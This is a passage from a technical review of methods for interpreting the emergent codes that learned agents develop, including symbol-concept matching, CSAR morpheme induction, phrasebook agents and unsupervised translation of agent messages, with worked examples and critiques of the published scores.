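| After the "and" transformation | 90% (81%) | 56% (19%) | 37% (1%) |

The evidence is strongest for "not". The transformation gave the predicted answer for every object in 81% of scenes, and in vector space it looked roughly like a reflection through a central point. The 90% result for "and" is less impressive than it seems because the rival theory reached 81%, but the gap between the two theories is much wider for whole scenes.

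These tests used only messages that already matched a known description, which may be the easiest part of the code to transform. The receiver's arithmetic may also partly explain why a linear transformation could express "not". If a receiver judged each object by a weighted sum of the numbers in the message, reversing their signs would reverse every decision, even if the agents had no general concept of negation. The actual receiver had more layers, so its design didn't guarantee this result. Andreas and Klein leave open what happens when several transformations apply in turn, as in "not (red or round)".

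*Neural Babel*, the UniReps project that translated similar vectors directly into rules, first had to isolate the information that distinguished one rule from another. Messages for the same rule had an average cosine similarity of 0.91 (1 means that two vectors point the same way), but messages for different rules averaged 0.87 because all the vectors shared a large component. Subtracting the average vector from each message changed these figures to 0.25 and −0.07, though both varied widely.

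The translator found the exact rule only 38% of the time, but the agents got 99.6% of test decisions right, so poor communication does not explain the shortfall. Some of the errors were unavoidable because the sender saw which objects were marked but not the rule behind the marking. When two rules fitted the same scene, the message could not show which one was meant. A translator that chooses each word separately might also mix words from two equally good rules, such as "red" and "not blue", which could account for some of its malformed output.

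### Giving each symbol one concept

Carmeli, Belinkov and Meir (2024), in *Concept-Best-Matching*, use human labels to build a dictionary. They count how often each symbol appears in messages about each concept, then pair symbols with concepts so that the total count is as high as possible. Each symbol gets at most one concept, and each concept at most one symbol. Suppose the counts are:

| | Red | Round |
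|---|---|---|
| Symbol A | 40 | 35 |
| Symbol B | 38 | 5 |

A greedy method takes the largest count first, so it pairs A with "red". This leaves only "round" for B, and the total is 40 + 5 = 45. Pairing A with "round" and B with "red" gives a higher total, 35 + 38 = 73. With two symbols, it is easy to try both options. For larger tables, the Hungarian algorithm finds the best assignment efficiently.

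The best assignment can still be a poor dictionary. If each target in the example has just one of the two properties, A refers to something red in 40 of its 75 uses, so a reader who looks up A and finds "round" will be wrong more often than right. The total of 73 out of 118 uses (62%) also needs to be compared with a baseline, because randomly shuffled symbols would average about 65 (55%).

Carmeli and colleagues divide the total by the number of symbols or concepts in each round, whichever is larger, so a perfect one-to-one code scores 1. They tested agents that had to describe sets of objects by rules such as "red triangle". The scores ranged from 0.23 to 0.73. The best code had 50 symbols for 50 concepts, and its receiver classified 92% of objects correctly. With rules of four concepts about the same objects, the scores were 0.23 and 0.24, although accuracy was still 77% and 63%.

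One sender used 18 symbols for the 50 concepts and scored 0.38. If the concepts were equally common, 18 symbols could cover at most 36% of them, so this sender was about as consistent as it could be with so few symbols. The method would also penalise a sender that used one symbol for all warm colours, because it would pair the symbol with one colour, such as red, and count orange and yellow as ambiguities. A low score may therefore mean that the agents' categories are broader than those on the list.

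Carmeli and colleagues found that small samples inflate the scores, which stabilized only with more than 500 examples. They don't report a score for shuffled messages, which would be a useful baseline for the longer rules. Suppose a sender describes shapes by always sending the same four symbols. If every rule specifies one of three horizontal and one of three vertical positions, all equally common, this sender would score 0.33 without communicating anything. The real agents scored 0.52 and 0.55 on the longer shape rules.

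### Two results from 2026

*Automated Semantic Rules Detection (ASRD) for Emergent Communication Interpretation*, published in January 2026, searched for constant symbols in messages about drawings of two shapes. It found 6, 8 or 10 rules per sender, depending on how the researchers processed the image features. The agents identified the target 24% of the time with 6 rules, 36% with 8 and 27% with 10, so the senders with the most rules were not the most successful.

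Some rules can also appear by chance. If four messages share an attribute and each has one of two symbols at random in a given position, all four will have the same symbol there one time in eight. The paper does not report how many rules the algorithm finds when the attributes are shuffled.

In *The Efficiency Attenuation Phenomenon* (Zhang, March 2026), two agents had to meet at a treasure on a 5×5 grid and could send each other one of four symbols at every step. A probe that predicted an agent's situation from its symbols reached 58% accuracy on the code the agents learned, where chance was 25%. It scored 100% on a hand-written code in which the symbol gave the direction of the treasure. Zhang concludes that the learned code was relevant to the task but opaque.

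The 58% is hard to interpret because Zhang doesn't report how common each situation was, or a score with shuffled labels. The 100% is also an unfair target, because two of the learned symbols made up 77% of all messages. If the four situations were equally common, these two symbols could each correctly identify at most 25% of cases, and the other two at most 23% combined. A probe that received one symbol at a time could then score at most 73%. Zhang also reports the entropy of the learned symbols as 2.6 bits, though the maximum for four symbols is 2.

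It isn't clear that the agents needed the messages. Each could see its own position and the treasure, so both could win by walking to it, at most eight steps away, and waiting. Agents with the learned code took 28.7 steps on average and those with the hand-written code took 43.2, but that may be only because the hand-written symbols made learning harder. Swapping the messages would have helped settle whether the agents needed them, but Zhang reports no such test.

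### Concepts that nobody thought to test

A probe can detect only the concepts its designer chose to test for. If Zhang's labels were the directions in the hand-written code, for example, a symbol that meant "I have arrived" would have looked like a poor word for a direction. The rule-detection algorithm identified one message as meaning "both shapes are filled, but they differ" only because the researchers had added "filled" to the names of the shapes. Belief matching can likewise choose only from its list of phrases. Even *Morpheme Induction for Emergent Language* (2025), which pairs words with meanings automatically, starts from meanings that people supply.

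Testing several concepts helps avoid misinterpreting the symbols. Chauhan and Bera compared their symbols with six candidate meanings. Knowing the symbol improved the best guess by 17.6 points for the goal's sector and by 16.7 points for the direction the vehicle had to steer. If they had tested only the sector, they might have described the symbols as unreliable names for places. They conclude that the code mixes the two, but the symbols may also convey something outside the six candidates.

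A poor score is even less informative if the researcher has tested only one hypothesis. *Bidirectional Emergent Language in Situated Environments* (2024) tested one in each of two games. In one game, a classifier that received only the messages predicted which target an agent would move towards with almost 80% accuracy. In the other, a version of Pong, the hypothesis that agents were sending their relative positions was less well supported. The agents might have been communicating their positions unreliably or communicating something else.

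Capone's agents show that a code can work without following the categories people would choose. Trained on reward alone, the sender grouped 239 kinds of rule under about 50 messages. Capone found little relation between these groups and people's English descriptions of the same rules.

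## Building a dictionary of message parts and speaking with it

If a sender has one string for a red circle and another for a red square, a translator will want to know which part of each string means "red". The strings have no spaces, so the translator has to work out at once where the parts begin and end and what they mean. Carmeli and colleagues' concept-best-matching avoids the search for boundaries by treating every symbol as a word. Machine translation of whole messages can avoid both tasks, but it produces no dictionary that a person could check or use to compose a new message.

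Linguists call the smallest meaningful parts of a language morphemes. "Unbreakable" has three: "un", "break" and "able". In *Morpheme Induction for Emergent Language*, Brendon Boldt and David Mortensen introduced an algorithm for finding morphemes in agents' messages. They call it CSAR, for count, select, ablate (remove) and repeat.

### How CSAR works

CSAR needs a log in which each message comes with a set of labels for what the message was about.

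1. List every unbroken string of symbols that occurs in any message, and every combination of labels that occurs in any label set. The strings are candidate forms and the combinations are candidate meanings.
2. Count how often each form occurs together with each meaning, and calculate a weight for the pair.
3. Add the pair with the highest weight to the dictionary.
4. Delete that form and that meaning from every record that contains both.
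5. Recalculate the weights and repeat until the forms or meanings run out.

Here is an invented log of five messages:

| Message | Labels |
|---|---|
| 7 4 1 | red, circle |
| 7 4 5 | red, square |
| 2 1 | blue, circle |
| 2 5 | blue, square |
| 9 3 | green, triangle |

The weight is the mutual information between two yes-or-no facts about a record, namely whether it contains the form and whether it contains the meaning:

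I(f; m) = Σ p(x, y) · log₂( p(x, y) / (p(x) · p(y)) )

The sum runs over the four combinations of yes and no. The form "7 4" occurs in two records out of five, and so does "red". They occur together in both of those records, and the other three have neither. The two mixed combinations never happen and add nothing, so the weight is

0.4 · log₂(0.4/0.16) + 0.6 · log₂(0.6/0.36) = 0.529 + 0.442 = 0.971 bits.

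| Form | Meaning | Records with both | Weight (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 4 | red | 2 | 0.971 |
| 7 | red | 2 | 0.971 |
| 1 | circle | 2 | 0.971 |
| 7 4 1 | red, circle | 1 | 0.722 |
| 7 4 | circle | 1 | 0.020 |

Several pairs tie for first place, and the tie-breaking rule that applies here selects the longer form, so "7 4" enters the dictionary as "red". CSAR then deletes "7 4" and "red" from the first two records, which leaves "1" with "circle" and "5" with "square". Without the deletion, "7" and "4" would each still have a weight of 0.971 with "red" and would get their own entries. CSAR next chooses "2" for "blue", "1" for "circle" and "5" for "square", in some order.

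The last record leads to a mistake because nothing in the log shows whether 9 means "green" and 3 means "triangle" or the other way round. All the possible pairs have a weight of 0.722. The tie-breaking rules prefer long forms and then small meanings, so "9 3" is paired with either "green" or "triangle", and the other label never gets a form. One more message, "9 1" for a green circle, would have prevented this.

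CSAR also never revises a choice. If an early pair is wrong, deleting it damages the evidence for later pairs. An attempt to search through different orders of selection took far too long to run.

### Tests on languages with known answers

Nobody knows the true morphemes of an emergent protocol, so the researchers first tested CSAR on artificial languages they generated from a dictionary. They varied ten features of these languages, such as whether a meaning had one form or three, whether forms were one symbol long or up to four, and whether the log held 50 messages or 500. Then they compared CSAR's dictionary with the real one.

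The score is F1, which combines the share of CSAR's entries that are right with the share of real entries it found. The exact version requires both the form and the meaning to match a real entry exactly, while the fuzzy version gives partial credit. The IBM models in the table are older statistical methods for matching words across two languages.

| Method | Exact F1 | Fuzzy F1 |
|---|---|---|
| CSAR | 0.79 | 0.90 |
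| IBM Model 3 | 0.38 | 0.73 |
| IBM Model 1 | 0.38 | 0.72 |
| Every whole message as its own entry | 0.10 | 0.44 |

The method in the last row analyses nothing and still gets a fuzzy score of 0.44, so the exact scores are more informative. CSAR's exact scores were about twice those of the competing methods. Most of its errors were a single symbol or label too many or too few.

CSAR's advantage is mainly in identifying what the parts mean. When only the forms counted, CSAR scored 0.87 and Morfessor, a program that divides words into parts without information about meaning, scored 0.83.

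CSAR's performance fell most with small logs, with forms that share symbols, and with codes where one form stands for several meanings at once. The green triangle example illustrates the problem with small logs. When forms share symbols, CSAR may cut a symbol out of the wrong form and leave a fragment behind. Changing the order of the forms from message to message made little difference because CSAR ignores where in a message a form occurs. For the same reason, it cannot record that a symbol means one thing at the start of a message and another at the end, as Havrylov and Titov found for their symbol 5747. Such a symbol would appear to have several meanings.

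The researchers also ran CSAR on English captions of photographs, using the objects people had labelled in each picture as the meanings. Most of the strongest entries are correct, including "cat" for cat, "stop sign" for stop sign and "skier" for a person with skis. CSAR also matched the synonyms "bike" and "bicycle" to the same meaning.

But the hundred strongest entries also include "bathroom" for sink, "kitchen" for oven, "snow" for skis and "street" for car. The labels cover objects but not rooms or snow, so CSAR matched these words to the closest available label. An English speaker will notice these mistakes, but in the dictionary of an emergent protocol, similar mistakes would look the same as correct entries.

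### What real protocols contained

The researchers then applied CSAR to agents from two kinds of game. In the first, the sender received the labels directly as numbers. These labels described either four attributes with four possible values each or eight attributes that were each present or absent. The second was Mu and Goodman's game with coloured shapes, in both the one-picture and set versions.

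Synonymy here is the entropy of the forms that express a given meaning, and polysemy is the entropy of the meanings a given form expresses. An entropy of 1 bit corresponds to two equally common alternatives, 2 bits to four, and 3 bits to eight.

| Game | Labels | Dictionary entries | Symbols per form | Labels per meaning | Synonymy | Polysemy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four attributes | 16 | 223 | 3.07 | 1.37 | 1.52 | 0.58 |
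| Eight attributes | 8 | 156 | 2.08 | 1.55 | 1.91 | 0.62 |
| One picture | 11 | 1,124 | 1.76 | 1.01 | 2.99 | 1.64 |
| Set, same pictures for both agents | 14 | 396 | 1.54 | 1.38 | 1.43 | 0.74 |
| Set, different pictures | 14 | 351 | 1.89 | 1.43 | 1.04 | 0.95 |

A perfectly regular code would need only one entry per label, but these dictionaries have about 14 to 100 times as many. Forms are often longer than one symbol, which is a problem for any method that treats each symbol as a word.

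Synonymy is higher than polysemy in every game. The researchers argue that this is because training penalizes a sender for ambiguous messages, which lead the receiver to pick the wrong target, but not for having eight ways of saying the same thing.

The one-picture game has by far the largest dictionary and probably the worst. Its hundred strongest entries include seven meanings for the symbol 29: ellipse, rectangle, triangle, gray, green, white and yellow. The messages were probably less ambiguous than this suggests, because the agents in Mu and Goodman's version of this game were right 97% of the time. The sender was more likely transmitting details of the picture that the labels leave out, which CSAR matched to colours and shapes that happened to occur with them. The paper gives no results for logs with shuffled labels, which would show how many entries CSAR finds by chance.

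The entries for the hardest game, where the agents saw different pictures, are easier to believe. The strongest is "3 6" for "not gray". Others are "7 7" for "not blue", "4 5" for "not yellow" and "6 12 6 12" for "green or yellow". The three negations have no symbol in common that could mean "not", so a reader could not have predicted "3 6" from the forms for "gray" and "not". In Andreas and Klein's vector messages, by contrast, a single transformation turned many different descriptions into their negations.

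Human languages also often pack several meanings into one form. The final "o" of Spanish *hablo*, "I speak", marks person, number and tense. *Discovering Properties of Inflectional Morphology in Neural Emergent Communication* (2026) reports that agents' codes also tend to fuse grammatical attributes. The strings in the hardest game also overlap a good deal ("3 6 3" has its own entry, as "white"). Fused meanings and overlapping forms are among the conditions in which CSAR did worst on the artificial languages, so its accuracy on real protocols may well be lower than 0.79.

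### Using the dictionary in the game

One way to check a dictionary is to compose messages with it and send them to the trained receiver. Lipinski, Sobey and colleagues did this before CSAR existed, in *Speaking Your Language* (2024), using a game about position. The receiver was given a long sequence of numbers with no repeats. The sender was given only a stretch of five, with the target blanked out, and could send three symbols. It had no information about where the stretch lay in the sequence, so it generally had to identify the target by a neighbour, as in "the number just right of 3".

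The researchers looked for message parts that went with particular numbers and positions, and for whole messages with a fixed meaning such as "second in the sequence". When they wrote messages using parts from this lexicon, the receiver found the target over 78% of the time, compared with over 90% for the agents' own messages. Guessing would succeed 25% of the time with three distractors, as in the paper's example. The result is strong evidence for their reading of the parts they used, but it does not cover the rest of the lexicon.

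Boldt and Mortensen (2026), in *Communicating in Emergent Language with an Induced Morphological Phrasebook*, extended the test to both speaking and listening. They built rule-based agents with no neural network, gave them a "phrasebook" of induced forms and meanings, and had them play with the neural agents in both roles. The researchers judge the induced morphemes effective for communicating.

A short phrasebook could be enough to speak competently but not to listen well. A speaker needs only one reliable form for each meaning and can ignore the other seven synonyms, but a listener has to recognise whichever one the sender chooses.

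Boldt and Mortensen also disabled parts of the procedures that build and use the phrasebook, to see what the agents' codes depend on. They found that both repetition and the order of the forms convey meaning. The earlier dictionaries probably contain examples of meaningful repetition. In the hardest shape game, "25 25 25" is translated as "and", while five 25s in a row are translated as "green, not, red". Reducing repeated symbols to one when cleaning the log would merge these two entries.

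The finding about order points to a limit of CSAR's input, which represents each meaning as an unordered set of labels. "Red and not a circle" and "a circle and not red" both become {red, circle, and, not}. If a sender distinguished them by putting the same forms in a different order, the dictionary could not capture the difference.

### Predicting which codes a phrasebook can handle

The usual measure of how regular a code is, topographic similarity, needs no dictionary. It takes every pair of messages and asks whether messages that resemble each other also have similar meanings:

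1. For each pair of records, measure how far apart the messages are, for instance by the number of symbols one would have to insert, delete or replace to turn one into the other.
2. Measure how far apart the meanings are, for instance by the number of attributes that differ.
3. Rank the pairs by each distance and correlate the two rankings, as in representational similarity analysis.

The real protocols scored between 0.04, for the game with one picture, and 0.39.

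Boldt and Mortensen found that another measure was more closely related to how well the phrasebook agents could speak and hear. This is normalised pointwise mutual information (NPMI), which Lipinski and colleagues had used to build their lexicon. For a form f and a meaning m,

NPMI(f, m) = log( p(f, m) / (p(f) · p(m)) ) / −log p(f, m)

NPMI is 1 if a message part and a concept always occur together, 0 if they are independent and −1 if they never occur together. In the log of five messages, "7 4" has an NPMI of 1 with "red" and 0.14 with "circle".

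Topographic similarity may predict less well because, unlike NPMI, it depends on how long each form is. In the same log, every part of a message has a fixed meaning, and a phrasebook with the right six or seven entries would translate the log perfectly. Yet its topographic similarity is only 0.76, because "red" takes two symbols and the other colours take one, so changing the colour from red alters more of the message. If 7 alone meant "red", the score would be 1. The effect is likely to be much larger in real protocols, whose forms are long and repetitive.

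NPMI also has a slight advantage in the comparison because Boldt and Mortensen calculate it from the same entries that the phrasebook agents use. A low value could reflect an irregular code or a mistake by the algorithm, and either would hurt the agents' play. A high value does not guarantee that a code has parts, because in the five-message log each whole message has an NPMI of 1 with its whole meaning. This is also a reason not to use NPMI to choose entries, and *Morpheme Induction for Emergent Language* reports that ordinary mutual information worked better for this. Mutual information gives "7 4 1" for "red circle" a lower weight than "7 4" for "red" because the shorter form explains more of the log.

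### What playing the game can and cannot confirm

Playing the game with messages composed from the dictionary is a stricter test than reading its entries, which can look plausible just because their author chose sensible labels. The receiver has never seen the labels and responds only to the symbols. If an entry reflects information that the sender transmits but the receiver ignores, using it will not help the receiver find the target. If an entry is missing a symbol, messages composed with it may fail. New combinations also test whether the parts keep their meanings when they appear next to different parts.

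Failure is harder to interpret than success. Even when each part of a composed message is right, the message may fail only because it is unlike anything in the receiver's training.

A wrong translation can also succeed at the task. If a phrasebook translated "bathroom" as "sink", a receiver using it would still do quite well at picking out photographs of bathrooms, since most of them contain a sink. To expose the mistake, a researcher would have to make the receiver choose between a photograph of a bathroom without a sink and one of a kitchen with a sink.

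Language models provide further evidence that codes have reusable parts. In *GlossoGen*, one agent sees the symptoms of a fictional alien, another knows the treatments, and every character they send takes time. When time was short and the agents could discuss conventions between rounds, several strong models abandoned English for terse codes that people could not understand. The agents could then produce and interpret new forms by filling the code's slots differently.

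The researchers also replaced one agent with a newcomer that had seen earlier messages and actions, but not the discussions in which the agents had defined their terms. Newcomers, including some models too weak to have invented a code, still learned the codes. They asked more questions about terms they could not break down into parts. A human translator with a similar log is in much the same position, except that the newcomers could ask their partners what a term meant.

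Playing the game does not make up for categories missing from the researcher's labels. If a sender had a form for shapes near the edge of a picture, CSAR would assign it to a colour or shape or leave it out. The phrasebook agents would be unlikely to expose the gap when speaking, because they also choose what to say from the researcher's labels and so would never try to say "near the edge".

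## Translating whole messages into sentences, with and without paired examples

In machine translation, a network receives a whole message and produces a whole sentence, without needing the list of labels that a dictionary depends on. The sentence can mention anything English can describe, including things that are not in the message.

### Learning from captions of the same images

If people have captioned the photographs that the agents saw, each message can be paired with a caption, and an ordinary translation network can learn from these pairs. Yao, Yu and colleagues (2022) used this method in *Linking Emergent and Natural Languages via Corpus Transfer* to measure how close emergent protocols are to human languages. They trained agents on a referential game with five combinations of vocabulary size and message length, ran each combination four times, and saved the agents at ten points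 in every run, which gave them 200 senders.

Each sender produced messages for photographs from COCO, a large collection of everyday scenes with human captions. A network then learned from 50,000 message-caption pairs to translate messages into captions. The researchers limited training to two passes through the data so that protocols closer to English would have an advantage. They scored the translations with ROUGE-L, which is based on the longest sequence of words that a translation and a caption share in the same order.

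They compared this score with a practical measure of the messages' usefulness. They trained a language model to predict 15 million symbols of a sender's messages, then trained it on a small amount of Hebrew or Romanian. The messages counted as more useful if the model then predicted that language better. The translation score's correlation with usefulness was 0.83 for Hebrew and 0.76 for Romanian. The correlations were 0.74 and 0.67 for the agents' success in the game, and 0.003 and 0.03 for topographic similarity.

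The 200 senders came from only 20 training runs, and in the runs the paper plots, both translation and usefulness rose steeply at first and then levelled off. Much of the correlation may therefore reflect the difference between senders that had barely started training and the rest. Usefulness is also only loosely related to meaning. Strings of balanced brackets, which mean nothing, also helped the language model. When Yao and colleagues shuffled the symbols within each message, the messages kept about 80% of their benefit for Romanian and almost 90% for Hebrew.

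Pairs can also come from situations instead of captions. Cope and McBurney (2024), in *Learning Translations*, built an agent that can join a team with an unfamiliar protocol. The agent first develops its own protocol by playing the same game with copies of itself. The researchers then take a log of the team's play, calculate which message the agent would have sent in each situation, and train a network to convert between the two protocols. When the log was short, this worked better in a driving game than imitating the team directly.

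Cope and McBurney also translated an agent's protocol into instructions for a person. To create the log, a player steered both cars for 70 rounds, and the researchers treated each key press as an instruction from the other car. The target language therefore had only three phrases: "Accelerate", "Turn Clockwise" and "Turn Anti-Clockwise". When the researchers played without knowing which agent was sending the instructions, they reached the goal faster with translated messages than with random ones. Directly imitated messages were no better than random. The translations describe what the listener should do, so a reader learns which way to turn but not where the goal is.

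### How translation without pairs works

Without pairs, the translator has a collection of messages and a collection of English sentences, and no record of which belong together. Lample, Ott and colleagues (2018), in *Phrase-Based & Neural Unsupervised Machine Translation*, described the principles that the successful systems for human languages had in common. Chronopoulou, Stojanovski and Fraser (2020), in *Reusing a Pretrained Language Model on Languages with Limited Corpora*, adapted the approach to languages with little text, which makes it a natural choice for agents' messages:

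1. Train a language model on a large amount of English. Add the agents' symbols to its vocabulary and continue training on both collections, so that one network represents messages and sentences in a shared space.
2. Delete or swap some of the words in a sentence and train the network to restore the original. Do the same with messages. The network learns what ordinary sentences and ordinary messages look like.
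3. Translate every real message into English with the current network, however badly. Then train the network to recover the real message from this translation.
4. Do the same in the other direction, starting from real English sentences.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 with the improved network.

Steps 3 and 4 are called back-translation. They create artificial pairs in which the input may be wrong but the output that the network learns to produce is always genuine. If x is a message, y is a sentence, v(x) is the network's current translation of x and u(y) is its current translation of y, back-translation minimises the average of

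−log P(x | v(x)) − log P(y | u(y))

A translator can get a perfect score while consistently swapping two meanings, such as by translating every message about cats into a sentence about dogs and the reverse. The same was true of the English descriptions that Denamganaï studied. Lample and colleagues call the task ill-posed because there are many ways to match two collections of text. Only patterns within the collections can rule out the swap. For example, if captions mention frisbees with dogs far more often than with cats, whatever the agents use for frisbees should also appear more often in messages about dogs.

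The two collections therefore need to cover similar subjects. Marchisio, Duh and Koehn (2020), in *When Does Unsupervised Machine Translation Work?*, trained a system on separate halves of a collection of United Nations documents. On the usual 100-point scale for translation quality, it scored 27.0 from French to English and 21.2 from Russian to English. When they replaced the English half with general web text, the scores fell to 3.9 and 0.7. A second run with the same French and English texts scored 17.4, so chance in training can also decide whether the method works at all.

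Even a modest number of paired examples is usually better than none. Kim, Graça and Ney (2020) found in *When and Why is Unsupervised Neural Machine Translation Useless?* that systems with 50,000 sentence pairs beat the best system without pairs in all their experiments.

### Messages about photographs

*Unsupervised Translation of Emergent Communication* applied the method to agents that played a game with COCO photographs. The sender described the target with six symbols from a vocabulary of 64, and the receiver chose among ten candidates. The agents shared a vision network that had already been trained on human labels to recognise objects. The researchers trained agents on four versions of the game with different kinds of distractor, using five random seeds per version, and then trained translators for three of the resulting protocols from each version.

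The English collection consisted of COCO captions, so it described the same kind of scene as the messages, and probably many of the same photographs. These conditions are about as favourable as they can be for translation without pairs. The researchers could have paired the messages with captions, but chose not to because of the possible bias. Their approach would matter most for a protocol whose inputs nobody had recorded.

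They used two main scores. BLEU measures how many short runs of words a translation shares with a human reference:

BLEU = 100 · b · (p₁ · p₂ · p₃ · p₄)^(1/4)

Here p₁ is the share of the translation's single words that also occur in the reference, and p₂, p₃ and p₄ are the same shares for runs of two, three and four words. The factor b is 1 unless the translation is shorter than the reference, when it lowers the score. One published translation is "A man on a court with a tennis racket", and the human caption is "A woman on a court with a tennis racket". The four shares are 8/9, 6/8, 5/7 and 4/6, which give a BLEU of about 75, although the translation gets the person wrong. "A tennis player waits to return a serve" might describe the same photograph correctly, but it would score 0 because it shares no three-word run with the caption.

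The CLIP score measures how well the translation fits the image. CLIP is a network trained on 400 million images and their captions from the web. It converts a text and an image into two lists of numbers, which are similar when the text fits the image. *CLIPScore* (2021) introduced the score to judge captions without human-written reference captions, and found that it matched human judgements more closely than existing measures did. The figures below are cosine similarities, without the factor of 2.5 in the original formula.

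| Source of the text | Distractors for a giraffe | Correct choice among ten | Variety of messages | BLEU | CLIP score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random game | Anything, such as a fire hydrant | 80% | 220 | 6.85 | 0.183 |
| Inter-category game | One picture from each of nine other categories | 78% | 210 | 9.21 | 0.191 |
| Supercategory game | Animals, such as a cow | 77% | 620 | 6.08 | 0.176 |
| Category game | Other giraffes | 71% | 110 | 7.41 | 0.180 |
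| Untrained agents | – | 14% | 21,000 | 0.07 | 0.151 |
| Chinese captions | – | – | – | 5.65 | – |
| Human English captions | – | – | – | – | 0.29 |

"Variety" is the number of equally common messages that would have the same entropy as the real ones. (The paper gives no unit for its entropies, but they must be in bits. In natural units, the untrained agents would have needed well over a million different messages, far more than there were photographs.)

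All four protocols scored far higher on BLEU than untrained agents' messages, and higher than Chinese captions translated in the same way. But the best CLIP score, 0.191, is only 29% of the way from the untrained agents' score to that of human captions, and the worst is 18% of the way.

The researchers suggest that the inter-category game scored best because it encourages messages about categories. This is plausible, but the comparison is based on three protocols per game, and the four games' CLIP scores differ by less than their standard errors. The supercategory game had the most varied messages and the lowest scores, which fits the researchers' view that varied messages are harder to translate.

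### What the scores can hide

The researchers suggest that the Chinese translations may have scored low because they had only about 30,000 Chinese captions, compared with agents' messages for more than 100,000 images. On BERTScore, which uses a language model to compare meanings, the Chinese translations did slightly better than any of the agents' (0.74 against 0.73). The comparison therefore does not show that the agents' codes are closer to English than Chinese is.

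The Chinese test better shows how the method goes wrong. The method translated a caption about two zebras strolling across grassland as "A herd of elephants walking across a lush green field". The sentence is fluent and gets the setting right but the animal wrong. Captions use "zebra" and "elephant" in similar contexts, so the patterns the method relies on hardly distinguish them. Anyone who reads Chinese can spot this mistake, but with an emergent protocol they would need to see the photograph.

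Some translations also add things that are not in the picture. One ends with "and a mouse", though the image shows no mouse. The researchers think the network had learned how long captions usually are and added words to reach that length. A translator trained on captions also learns other patterns, such as that captions often begin with "A man" and that laptops tend to be on tables. Some of its output will therefore match a human caption even if the message contributes nothing.

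The researchers' method of calculating BLEU makes such matches more likely. Each COCO photograph has five captions, and they kept the highest of the five scores, reasoning that a good translation need only resemble one caption. This is fair to good translations but also helps vague ones. If a stock phrase had a 10% chance of appearing in any one caption, independently of the others, it would have a 41% chance of appearing in at least one of the five.

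The untrained agents are a poor control for this problem. Their translator seems not to have produced normal captions, since none of the word sequences in its output occurred in the training text. Almost any fluent caption would score higher than 0.07 BLEU. The gap between 0.07 and 9.21 therefore reflects both writing sentences that look like captions and writing the right one for the message.

Another limitation is that the agents used few different messages. The channel allowed 64⁶ messages, or about 69 billion, but the agents' messages were only as varied as a set of 110 to 620 equally common ones. Depending on the game, only 0.8% to 6.9% of the test messages were absent from training, so the test barely measures whether the translator can handle new messages. Because the translator always picks the most likely next word, it also gives the same sentence for every photograph that has the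 same message. It can't describe details that distinguish those photographs, so any such details in its output are invented.

The published examples are weak evidence of typical quality because the researchers selected them from the 1,000 translations with the highest BLEU scores. Some would look good by luck. If one photograph in 30 showed tennis and the translator wrote about tennis at random one time in 30, five or six of 5,000 photographs would still get a matching translation.

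There is separate evidence that the messages carry information about what the images show. For photographs with a single kind of object, the researchers used a classifier to predict, from the message alone, which of 12 broad groups the object belonged to. The classifier reached an F1 score of 0.64, and for 67% of the messages, more than half of the images belonged to one group. Some of this information probably reached the translations, but the published scores do not show how much.

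### Separating the message from the translator's expectations

Shuffling would give a simple baseline here, as it does for purity and probes. Each translation would get a BLEU score against the captions of another image, again using the best of five, and any remaining score would come from the translator's general knowledge of captions. The same shuffle would show what CLIP score a fluent caption gets for the wrong picture. If that score were higher than 0.151, the translations would have covered less than 29% of the distance to human captions.

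Another option is to test whether a translation identifies its image. *Guiding Image Captioning Models Toward More Specific Captions* (2023) does this for ordinary captions by measuring how often CLIP ranks the right image first. In the agents' game, CLIP would use the translation to choose among the same ten candidates as the receiver. Its accuracy could be compared directly with the receiver's 71 to 80%, and stock phrases such as "a man standing" would do little to raise it.

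*Unsupervised Translation of Emergent Communication* suggests that future work could translate a message into English and back, then use the receiver to assess how much of the original was preserved. If the receiver still picks the right image, the English must have kept the information it needs. But the test would miss a translator that consistently swapped cats and dogs, because translating back would undo the swap.

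Catching the swap requires English from someone outside the system. A researcher could translate a human caption into the agents' symbols and give the result to the receiver. If the translator had swapped cats and dogs, a caption about a cat would lead the receiver to choose a photograph of a dog. The translators already work in this direction, and the researchers compared their output with the sender's real messages for the same photographs. BLEU was 39.3 for the category game and 14.6 for the supercategory game. The messages are so repetitive (one published example is 35, 40, 40, 40, 40, 40) that a translator could get many symbols right by guessing the common ones. This makes the scores hard to interpret, and the receiver's choices would be a better test.

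### Different protocols succeed on different images

The researchers also checked whether translators of separately trained protocols described the same photographs well. Their scores on each photograph were essentially uncorrelated, even when the agents had played the same version of the game and differed only in their random seed.

The researchers conclude that each pair of agents develops its own distinct protocol. The result is surprising in any case, because some photographs ought to be easier than others for every translator. A tennis match, for example, looks distinctive and has predictable captions. If all the protocols had separate messages for tennis and all the translators had identified them, the translators' scores should have been correlated.

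The protocols may not be the only cause of the disagreement. Marchisio and colleagues found that two runs on the same French and English texts could differ by more than 13 points, so two translators trained on the same agent protocol might also succeed on different images. Training several translators for one protocol and correlating their scores would show how much of the disagreement comes from the agents.

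### When translation without pairs is possible in principle

Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues (2022), in *A Theory of Unsupervised Translation Motivated by Understanding Animal Communication*, developed a mathematical account of the problem with whales in mind. They assume that a correct translator exists, even if nobody knows it, and that there is a "prior" ρ, which gives the plausibility of any English text as a translation. A language model could supply the prior. The method considers every translator f in some family and picks the one whose translations of the observed texts x₁ to x_m are the most plausible overall, by minimising

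Σ_i log( 1 / ρ(f(x_i)) )

A wrong translator may produce one plausible sentence, but its output has to stay plausible across many texts. Suppose it translates "reef" as "ocean basin". "I just returned from the ocean basin" is plausible, but a later sentence about seeing many turtles there is not, because turtles do not live that deep.

Goldwasser and colleagues illustrate the idea with three Welsh sentences (*bwytaodd siarc siarc*, *bwytaodd eog bennog* and *bwytaodd siarc eog*) and four English ones ("sharks eat salmon", "salmon eat herring", "sharks eat sharks" and "herring eat mysidacea"), none of them paired. *Bwytaodd* is in every Welsh sentence, so it should mean "eat". Only *siarc* occurs twice in one sentence, as "sharks" does in English, so it should mean "sharks". *Eog* appears with *siarc*, so it must be "salmon", which leaves "herring" for *bennog*. This is the only solution consistent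 with the pattern of who eats whom.

In a general version of this example, the languages describe relations among r things on one side and n on the other. Each thing on the English side has d relations on average, and α measures how far the two sides agree about them, from 0 to 1. With m observed sentences, the share of wrong translations is, with high probability, at most on the order of

log n / (α² d) + (1/α) · √(r log n / m)

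More sentences shrink the second term but not the first, which depends on how much the languages can express and how closely they agree. A world with few relations leaves ambiguities that no amount of text resolves. If the Welsh speakers had said only that salmon eat herring, *eog* could just as well have meant "sharks" and *bennog* "salmon". Richer languages are therefore easier to translate, as long as words keep their meanings across sentences.

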